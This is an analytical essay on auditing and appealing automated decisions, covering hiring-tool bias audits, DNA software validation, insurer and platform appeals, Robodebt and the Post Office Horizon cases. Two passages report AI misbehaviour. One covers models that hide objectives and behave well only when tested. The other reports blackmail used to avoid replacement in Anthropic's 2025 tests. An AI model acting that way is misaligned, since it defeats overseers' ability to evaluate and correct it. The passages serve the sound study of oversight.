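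A group ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. If a tool wrongly rejects ten women and wrongly advances ten other women, the women's selection rate is the same as if it had made no mistakes. Some researchers therefore want audits to examine individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that uses protected characteristics to check each decision for bias, and recommends having a person review any flagged decision. The employer must keep information about those characteristics out of the scoring. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that hiring software record each claim it makes about a candidate and the source of that claim. An auditor could use those records for the annual statistics, and a rejected applicant could use her record to dispute the decision.

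### DNA software that meets the standard

A more technical audit can still leave out the case that matters. American courts now often hear DNA evidence that a lab has calculated with probabilistic genotyping software. A swab from a weapon may contain DNA from several people, and the software calculates how well the mixture fits a suspect. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | suspect did not contribute)

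A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture as if it isn't. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say labs have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

Each lab must test the software before using it on real cases. A 2020 US standard, ASB 018, specifies what the tests must include. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) extracted every requirement that the standard introduces with "shall" and interpreted each one as leniently as they could. On that interpretation, all five of the STRmix test reports they checked, from four labs, could pass. The standard's stated purpose for the tests is to establish the kinds of DNA sample on which the software is reliable, but they found that none of the four labs had used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample.

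One reason is that labs can test the software without testing the people who use it. An analyst has to enter how many people contributed to a mixture. In New York City's tests, analysts underestimated that number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of those samples then produced results that wrongly pointed away from a true contributor. Two other labs entered the correct number, which no analyst knows in a real case. The standard allows this because it covers measuring accuracy and evaluating the analyst's inputs, but not measuring how the inputs affect accuracy.

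Labs also did not have to say in advance what would count as failure. Maryland's state police found false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The main accuracy tests included only 17 five-person mixtures. Even if the software had handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could have been as high as 16 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/17), at 95 percent confidence).

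A defendant might say that his brother handled the weapon. Brothers share a lot of DNA, so the software is more likely to implicate the wrong one. Only two of the four labs had deliberately tested mixtures from relatives. If one of the other two had analysed the swab, the prosecution could correctly say that the software met the national standard, and the defendant could correctly reply that the lab had not deliberately tested it on a case like his.

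The study has limits. Jin and colleagues expected about 100 such reports to exist in the US but found only five. Three of those are older than the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. Their lenient reading shows what the standard permits, but an official assessor might be stricter. Two of the researchers also often testify as experts in cases that involve this software. But their main point depends on the wording of the standard, which anyone can check.

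Judges have used these tests in two ways. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the standards in favour of admitting the evidence. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the sample in the case fell outside the range that the lab's own tests had covered. The second approach is much better because it treats the test report as evidence about particular kinds of sample, and it let an audit correct what would have happened in an individual case.

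### What an auditor of a general-purpose model can see

A DNA lab can mix samples from known people and check the software's answer. Auditors of general-purpose AI models rarely have anything so definite, and what they can find depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a ranking of access levels. The main ones are:

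| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to the auditor's prompts | That the model can do something dangerous, or how often it fails a given test |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, such as the company's own test records | Whether the company followed its procedures and described its results accurately |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal data | Clues to how the model produced an answer |
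| White-box | The model's weights and its internal activity as it runs | Signs of deception or a hidden objective, but not yet proof that there are none |

Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute test leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Seth and Sankarapu judge that the access these evaluators routinely get falls short of what recent safety laws implicitly require.

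They say that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. But a model that pursues a hidden objective only when nobody is testing it would produce the same test record as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough to measure bias or to show that a model has some capability. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural evidence, and want companies to let evaluators look inside models as well.

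Suppose that 10 percent of models have a hidden objective, and that a test catches half of them with no false positives. Of 100 models, 95 pass, and 5 of those have a hidden objective, so passing lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 5. If the models with hidden objectives always detect the test and behave well during it, all 100 pass and the probability stays at 10 percent. The value of a pass therefore depends on the share of bad models the test catches, which a behavioural test doesn't measure.

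Researchers can estimate how well audits find faults by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking auditors to find it, since they then know what the audit should find. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. A planted objective may be easier to find, though, than one that arises in ordinary training. Seth and Sankarapu also cite tests of *probes*, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. A probe this accurate could still be hard to use if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

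The weakest step in the argument is the claim about what the law requires. Most of the rules that Seth and Sankarapu analyse call for companies to document tests and manage risks, and a company can do both without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say the rules implicitly require such proof, and they present this as a description of the text, though it seems to take a good deal of interpretation. But a regulator or customer who reads that a model "passed its safety evaluation" may well take this to mean that it has been proven to have no hidden objective.

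One response is to grade the audit itself. Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), propose four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced AI companies. These range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then see how thorough an audit was. The strongest objection is that a more thorough audit doesn't help if nobody knows how to interpret what it finds. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for examining a model's internals are not mature enough to close the gap. A high grade could then give people more confidence than the evidence supports, much as compliance with ASB 018 can. The grades would be more useful if each came with the share of planted faults that auditors with that level of access had found.

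### How audits go wrong

The most familiar problem is that the audited organisation pays the auditor. In New York, employers choose their own auditors. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor judged whether tools "passed" various standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool on any standard. Employers may have chosen not to publish failures, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient.

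An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution. New York could copy most of this, since nothing about hiring software requires the employer to pick the auditor. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders trust companies' audits of themselves even less, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

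An audit can also rely on data from other companies' applicants, or on made-up data. Local Law 144 lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for meaningful statistics. In at least one audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be similar for every group, however biased the tool is. The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that published the audit.

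An audit can also become outdated when the system changes after the test. The law requires a new audit every year, but some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. The reports often did not identify which version of the tool the auditor had examined. If a vendor had replaced its model between audits, a reader could not have told whether the later audit covered the new model. The employer would have met the annual deadline without learning anything about the software it was using to reject people that year.

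Some audits measure something easy to calculate that doesn't answer the important question. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, describes a reporter who answered every question from an AI interview app in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that gave everyone a 6, whatever language they spoke, would treat all groups equally and still be useless. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) tries to broaden the New York audit by also examining how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. This could prompt someone to ask whether the app can recognise English, but they would have to test the app to find out.

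Finally, an AI system may detect a test and behave differently, which a fuel pump can do only if someone has programmed it to cheat. Anthropic found signs of this in 2025, when it placed AI models in fictional companies where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. Anthropic did not control which runs led to which statement, so something else could explain part of the difference. But if tests make a model behave better, test results will understate how often it misbehaves in use.

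### An audit that companies acted on

Audits can lead to better systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, whose sex was already known. The programs misclassified 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

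Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then, the three companies had updated their software, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for the same group. This comparison makes the result persuasive, because Amazon and Kairos should have improved too if the whole industry had been improving anyway.

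The audit avoided several of the problems above. The companies did not pay for it or control its publication, and the researchers had a reference value for every photograph. But the second test used the same photographs as the first, so it can't show how much the software improved for the people customers used it on.

### What would show that certification reduces errors

Comparing certified systems with uncertified ones isn't enough to show whether certification reduces errors in use. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, and their systems might have had fewer errors anyway. Counting complaints before and after a system is certified isn't enough either, because the certificate itself may discourage people from complaining.

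The Gujarat experiment suggests a better design. A government that wants to certify its benefits systems probably can't assess them all at once, so it could choose by lottery which to assess first. After a year, reviewers would take random samples of decisions from both groups and decide each case again from the original evidence, without knowing which systems had been certified. They would count wrongful refusals separately from overpayments, so a system could not appear to improve just by refusing more people.

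If certification halved the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, reviewers would need to check about 2,300 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it reduced the rate only to 1.5 percent, they would need to check about 10,800. In practice they would need even more, because one software fault can cause many of the errors in the same agency. The lottery would therefore also have to include a fair number of agencies.

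Researchers could run a cheaper but weaker test during the EU's transition to its new AI rules by comparing lenders whose older credit-scoring systems are exempt with lenders whose newer ones must comply. The test is weaker because lenders choose when to replace their software, and new software may be better for reasons unrelated to the law. Lenders would also have to approve a small random share of the people they would normally turn down, so that researchers could see which of them repaid.

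## Whether people contest, and whether contests correct the system

Nobody yet knows how many errors certification prevents in AI systems. Individual contests have a longer record, partly because American health insurers and European online platforms must publish how often people win them. Those figures are a fair guide to how often contests change single decisions, but the best evidence on whether contests also correct the system behind those decisions comes from a few well-documented scandals and lawsuits.

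### Four million refusals of medical care

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Some use AI to review the requests. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

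The success rate of appeals doesn't show that about four refusals in five are wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to take the time to appeal when the patient has a strong case. The plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against the insurer UnitedHealth drew a similar faulty inference. They alleged that nH Predict, a tool for predicting how much care a patient needs, had a 90 percent error rate, because about that share of appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

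The 2024 figures amount to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about 9 percent of all their refusals. Nobody reviewed the 88.5 percent that patients did not appeal, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if all of those refusals were right, to about 98 percent, if all were wrong. Even the lower figure is correct only if every reversal corrected a mistake, and KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal.

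A random sample gives a much better answer. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's watchdog drew 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors then reviewed the files. They found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The table sets this beside KFF's appeal figures for the same year:

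| Of every 1,000 refusals in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients or doctors appealed | 75 |
| Insurers reversed on appeal | at least 60 |
| Wrong under Medicare's coverage rules | 130 |
| Wrong, and reversed within three months | 30 |
| Wrong, and not reversed by then | 100 |

The first two rows cover all insurers for the whole year and the other three come from the sample, so the two groups don't match exactly. With 250 files, the figure of 130 could also be off by about 40 either way. But the reversal rate was clearly misleading in both directions. It made refusals look about six times as unreliable as they were, and it didn't show that most of the wrongly refused patients were still without approval three months later.

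Reversal rates also depend on the kind of care and on how the appeal works. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The figure for long-term care hospitals was 36 percent, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*, which summarises a companion report.

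KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests. The rate was higher in 2024, but the 2025 figure covers only six insurers, so the drop doesn't show that refusals became more accurate. In Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, the 2025 rate was 47 percent. Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse a larger share of refusals partly because they must send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0 percent may have received no appeals.

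The inspector general's sample also shows that an appeal can succeed without correcting anything else. One insurer refused a $365 MRI scan to a patient who still had pain and weakness in her hand five months after a fall, because its criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare has no such rule, and the reviewing doctors said that an X-ray might miss the injury. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal, but the reversal did not oblige it to drop the X-ray rule for other patients.

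### Moderation decisions by the million

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account, first with the platform and then with an out-of-court body. Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard tallied the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed their decisions in 39 percent of 45 million complaints. The rate was about 10 percent at YouTube, 46 percent at TikTok, and more than 90 percent at the shopping services SHEIN and Google Shopping.

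Successful appeals can still establish a minimum error rate, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. If a platform reverses a decision only when it judges that decision wrong on the original evidence, it has made at least as many wrong decisions as reversals, however few people appealed. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3 percent, and reverses 47,000 removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36 percent of those reversals happened for some other reason, such as goodwill. If it reverses only 20,000, it may have met the target or missed it badly.

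All three work for Meta, which has an interest in how people judge moderation, but their argument is simple arithmetic. They also point out that a platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate, because EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy without defining the term. The platform could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

The minimum also holds only if the reversals and the decisions come from the same set, and it isn't clear that TikTok's do. TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions in the second half of 2025 and filed 169 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database. If the two counts cover the same decisions, at least 4 percent were wrong. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports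 and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms studied. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported heavy use of full automation but filed no fully automated decisions in the database.

An outside reviewer should help, but only if it gets the case file. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one of the out-of-court bodies, 88 percent of which went against the platform. But in most cases the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the user won by default. When the reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

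Account suspensions were the worst case. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but it got the content it needed to decide on the merits in fewer than 150. A user can therefore win without anyone having looked at what she posted. Even then, she may not get her account back, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. The centre often doesn't learn whether they comply.

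### How Robodebt survived its defeats

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt began in 2015 and compared people's past welfare payments with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, which the software spread evenly over the fortnights. If the person could not show what she had actually earned, the welfare agency, Centrelink, treated the average as fact and demanded money back.

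Suppose a woman claims benefits for 13 fortnights while she is out of work, and then earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software will calculate that she was overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight without work. She gets a demand for A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly.

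In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt and that Centrelink had to prove one. Carney made several more rulings like this, yet the scheme continued until November 2019.

This was possible because a ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only the case in front of it. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, so other claimants and their advisers usually did not know about them. Centrelink could have appealed to the second level, which published its rulings, and the question could then have reached the Federal Court. Instead, it accepted its losses. Each loss affected only one debt, whereas an appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk. Most people never reached the tribunal, and many paid because they no longer had payslips from years before.

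In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the whole system in 2017, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and the scheme continued.

Another individual case finally succeeded. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged a debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, but Centrelink recalculated it to zero, which left the court little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund Centrelink had taken towards an alleged debt of almost A$3,000. Centrelink dropped most of that debt too, but she still asked the court to declare the demand unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the following May it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. Amato's argument was much the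 same as Carney's. The main difference was that she had put it to a court, whose ruling the government could not quietly accept while carrying on as before.

### The Post Office and the presumption of correctness

Sub-postmasters run local branches of the UK Post Office as their own businesses. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed a shortfall. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

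Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster's best evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which she could not see.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, argued in court in 2007 that Horizon had created his shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer. The judge found that the losses were real and ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

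Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, had lawyers and an expert at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for fuller disclosure of Horizon data and did not get it. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that affected dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than hers, so it would not have explained her losses, but it would have helped her expert challenge the claim that the system was reliable. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

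One branch's accounts could not reveal the pattern. Suppose in one year a software fault causes a large shortfall at 100 branches and theft causes one at 50. Two thirds of the people under suspicion are then innocent, but each court sees one branch with money missing and a system that is presumed to work. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare the branches. Many sub-postmasters said helpline staff told them that nobody else had the problem.

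The High Court reached a different conclusion in December 2019, in a case that Alan Bates and 554 other claimants brought. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without waiting for individual appeals.

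Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025 on how courts should treat evidence from software, but this did not itself change the law. A new rule would have to deal with the problem that led to the repeal, since a duty to prove that every computer works would apply to breathalysers and text messages as well as accounting systems. A narrower rule could require the side relying on a system to disclose the system's known faults, which would have helped Misra without requiring her to find a bug first.

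### What defence lawyers run into

Software can be harder to notice in American criminal cases than in the Horizon cases, where defendants could at least see that a computer record was the main evidence. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023 about challenging tools such as facial recognition and DNA software. Thirteen were public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and the other four gave public defenders technical or legal help.

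Some suspected that the police had hidden their use of facial recognition. An officer may run a photograph through the software, pick a likely match and show a witness that person's picture along with five others. If the witness identifies that person, the prosecution presents the identification as evidence and calls the software's match only a lead. The defence usually can't ask for a hearing on the software's reliability, because such hearings are only for evidence that the prosecution will use at trial.

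In other cases the information did not exist or the defence could not get it. One defender said that police kept only the first eight of about 200 possible matches. Another participant asked a software company for its bug reports and learned there were none. Companies refused to release their code, saying it was a trade secret. Laboratories often ran DNA software only on the prosecution's version of events. The defence could ask for another run, for instance to test whether a suspect's brother fits the sample, but the laboratory might tell the prosecution, which would reveal the defence's strategy.

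Experts were scarce too. Many work for the software companies or for government laboratories, and in one area the courts paid defence experts only after they had done the work. Participants also described judges who deferred to the police, and jurors who mistook a very large likelihood ratio for certainty.

Once a judge had allowed detailed scrutiny of the software and the defence was close to succeeding, the prosecution or the company might withdraw the evidence, or the prosecution might offer a better plea deal. Defenders have to accept what is best for their clients, but several had mixed feelings about doing so because the next defendant would face the same untested software.

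The study can't show how often any of this happens. Jin and Salehi recruited mainly through a defence lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not interview prosecutors, judges or software companies. But the accounts are specific, and the withdrawals resemble what Centrelink did when it dropped the debts of people who went to court.

### Why people with good cases give up

Many people never contest a decision. Some don't know that software played a part in it, and the rules on telling them are weak. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the US government dropped a requirement that federal agencies notify people about their use of AI, though it kept a right to appeal. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says this creates no enforceable right. Others know about the decision but can't find out how to appeal. Lyons and colleagues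 cite a survey of 519 social media users in which many of the 230 who had appealed described problems such as a lack of instructions or no reply.

Cost puts off many of the rest, since it seldom makes sense to spend £10,000 on recovering £2,000. Fear can matter even more. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, was charged with stealing £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, though she had not been dishonest, because the Post Office would then drop the theft charge and she would be less likely to go to prison. In the statistics, a plea like hers looks like proof that Horizon was right. In Australia, the Royal Commission found that the minister then responsible for Robodebt had used recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism, a finding the minister disputed.

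A person who wins a challenge may not help anyone else affected by the same system. In an early dispute over Horizon, the Post Office sued Julie Wolstenholme, who ran a branch in Lancashire. In 2004 a computer expert agreed on by both sides reported that parts of the system were defective, and the Post Office settled on confidential terms. Castleton's trial was more than two years later, and Misra's more than six. The Houston teachers' case also ended in a settlement. Settling is often sensible for both sides, but it lets an organisation buy one person's silence without fixing the fault.

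### Whether pooling cases solves the problem

Lawyers who defend individual rights reply that people can contest decisions together. A class action spreads the cost of experts over thousands of people and lets them compare files, and the organisation can't end it by cancelling one person's debt. Horizon is the best evidence for this. Individual defendants failed for years to prove that the system was at fault, but the 555 claimants who sued together were able to prove it once they got access to Fujitsu's error records.

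But they did so twenty years after the Post Office began installing Horizon, and only because an outside investor funded the case. They settled for £57.75 million shortly before the judgment on Horizon, and about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs. The remainder came to a little over £20,000 each, much less than many had lost. Later government schemes paid them more. A group with a weaker case or smaller losses might not have found an investor.

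The Robodebt class action recovered more money but did less to expose the fault. It began in November 2019, the month the government conceded Amato's case. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government gave up the debts and paid another A$112 million, but the case settled without a trial about what officials had known. After the Royal Commission published evidence about this, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The first settlement had evidently been too low, because the claimants had not seen documents that would have strengthened their case.

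Pooling claims also requires a shared fault. If 1,000 people receive wrong decisions because of 1,000 separate data errors, a court has no common question to decide. In the United States, many consumer contracts require private arbitration and forbid class actions, so people refused loans may be unable to bring a joint claim even when the fault is shared.

Lawyers can share knowledge without combining their cases. One defender in Jin and Salehi's study said that having technical experts in the office made a "night and day" difference because lawyers could get quick advice. Most offices can't afford them. A permanent team of such experts seems a better investment than occasional large lawsuits, since it can recognise the same fault in a second case before anyone has gone to prison.

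The reply is right about what pooled cases can achieve, but it leaves out how the first few people find each other. Pooled cases are also closer to an audit than to an ordinary appeal. The case against Horizon succeeded mostly through a comparison of system records, which the Post Office could have commissioned itself in 2004.

### Individual contests that corrected a system

Some contests have corrected systems much faster. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, depends on earnings in a fixed monthly period, which the software takes from employers' payroll reports. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers had paydays close to the end of that period. When a weekend or public holiday meant they were paid early, the software counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

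Their total earnings were recorded correctly, but they still lost money. They could earn about £200 a month before their benefit fell by 63 pence for each extra pound. In a month without wages they could not use this allowance, so they lost about £126 (0.63 × £200) each time. Their incomes also swung unpredictably, which made it hard to pay rent.

The software applied the regulations as the department read them. The Court of Appeal ruled in June 2020 that the department had acted irrationally by not dealing with the problem, and that November the government changed the regulations for everyone in the same position. The department had known about the problem and defended its rule, so better testing against that rule would not have helped.

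A contest can also reveal an ordinary software fault. From 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that a lawsuit by some of them had uncovered a mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy, and that the mistake gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. The state's staff had not noticed it. A test on a few patients with known needs might have found it before launch, but apparently nobody had run one.

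Johnson, Amato and the Arkansas claimants all had lawyers who challenged the rule or the software as well as the result, and they took their cases to courts with power over the agency. Amato also had to refuse an easier way to end the case. Few people who appeal a refused scan or a suspended account have such a lawyer or access to such a court.

A reviewer that handles many disputes can also notice patterns without a lawsuit. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of them. This is not an error rate, because users chose which disputes to bring, but a platform can use it to decide where to look for errors. The result would be more impressive if the centre could show that the platforms had changed how they apply their rules.

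### What data would settle the question

The first missing figure is the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. A regulator could draw 1,000 unappealed refusals at random and have doctors decide each one again from the original file. If 13 percent were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The doctors would separately record which refusals a new document would have changed, since those call for clearer forms rather than better judgement.

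An experiment could show what keeps people from appealing. Suppose a regulator offers free help to a random 10,000 of 20,000 refused patients. In the group without help, 1,150 appeal and 930 win, much as in 2024. In the group with help, 3,000 appeal and 1,500 win. The offer has produced 1,850 extra appeals and 570 extra wins, a success rate of 31 percent among people who would not otherwise have appealed. A rate near 80 percent would mean that many people with equally strong cases do not appeal without help. A rate near zero would mean that the people with good cases were already appealing.

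To measure whether contests correct the system, organisations would have to record the cause of each reversal and count how many other decisions they changed for the same reason. By that measure, each of Carney's rulings corrected one debt, while Amato's case led to refunds on hundreds of thousands of debts. A regulator could also randomly choose half of the recorded causes and require organisations to search for similar cases and fix the underlying fault. If errors from those causes became rarer than errors from the others over the next year, that would show that contests correct the system when somebody follows them up.

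Current reporting falls well short of this. The US Medicare agency is testing more detailed data collection in 2026 and expects to require it from all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027, according to KFF. The HHS Office of Inspector General wants the agency to collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. Those data would show which contractors' refusals are repeatedly overturned on appeal, but would not distinguish a wrong refusal that nobody appealed from a correct one.

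## Joining the two: records, proofs and duties to reopen cases

An appeal can expose a fault that testers never thought to look for, while testing can find faults that most of the people affected will never notice. But the finding usually stays with the tribunal, which corrects one claim, or with the assessor, who files a report. Anyone who wants to combine the two checks therefore has to explain how findings from one will reach the other.

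### Kaminski's two-part proposal

Kaminski would give individuals due process rights and also regulate whole systems through "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies work out together how to meet the law's goals. Kaminski treats the GDPR as an example of both. It lets people obtain information and contest some decisions, and it makes organisations assess risks and answer to a regulator.

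The system-wide part relies on collaboration between regulators and companies, which Kaminski argues will fail unless the public and affected groups can hold it to account. The GDPR mostly leaves them out. Individual rights can partly fill that gap. A refused borrower who obtains an explanation can publish it, and Kaminski suggests the public may find one person's story of discrimination easier to accept than an agency's statistics. Even someone who cares only about error rates therefore has a reason to want individual rights.

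Kaminski accepts that the two parts will sometimes be in tension. The most serious risk is that each becomes an excuse for neglecting the other. Suppose testing removes half of a system's errors and appeals correct 5 percent of the rest, so about 48 percent of the errors survive. If the agency then cuts its testing because claimants can always appeal, and testing removes only 40 percent, 57 percent survive. That is worse than the original testing with no appeals. Courts can make the opposite mistake by relying on a certificate instead of examining the individual case. Robodebt continued for more than two years after tribunal rulings and an ombudsman's investigation in 2017.

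Defenders of a combined system can answer that this happens only when appeal reviewers and system assessors rely on each other's work without checking it. An operator could be required to show that the certified system made the decision before it relies on the certificate in an individual case, and to show what it changed when people won before it cites its appeals process to an assessor. This answer seems right, but it depends on records and duties that many operators don't have.

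### Which version decided the claim?

Suppose an assessor certifies version 4.1 of a benefits system in January. In March the agency installs version 4.2, which drops the housing supplement for people who moved mid-month. In April the agency refuses a woman the supplement and tells the tribunal that its system is certified. The tribunal needs to know which version decided her claim.

The simplest useful record is a signed case file, which German speed cameras already produce. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. The PTB warns that if officials alter a signed file, even to hide other drivers' identities, they destroy the proof that it is genuine.

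A signature protects only what the device stored, so it could not settle the dispute over missing raw data. It can also be valid when the reading is wrong. A benefits agency would probably hold its own key, so it could change a file and sign it again.

The agency could also keep a log of which version was running on each date. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that a log is an ordinary computer file, so someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened, as hackers do to hide break-ins. The usual protection is to restrict access or send the entries to a separate computer. If an independent body runs that computer, the agency can't secretly change the recorded installation date of version 4.2 from March to May.

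A cryptographic commitment offers protection even if the agency controls every computer. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document that a third party keeps. In a typical version, the agency calculates a short value from a file and a random number, called the opening key, and publishes the value. Nobody can work out the file from the value. If the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result matches. In practice the agency can't find a different file that would also match. Without the random number, a neighbour could discover a claimant's earnings by trying every figure up to $5,000 until one produced the published value.

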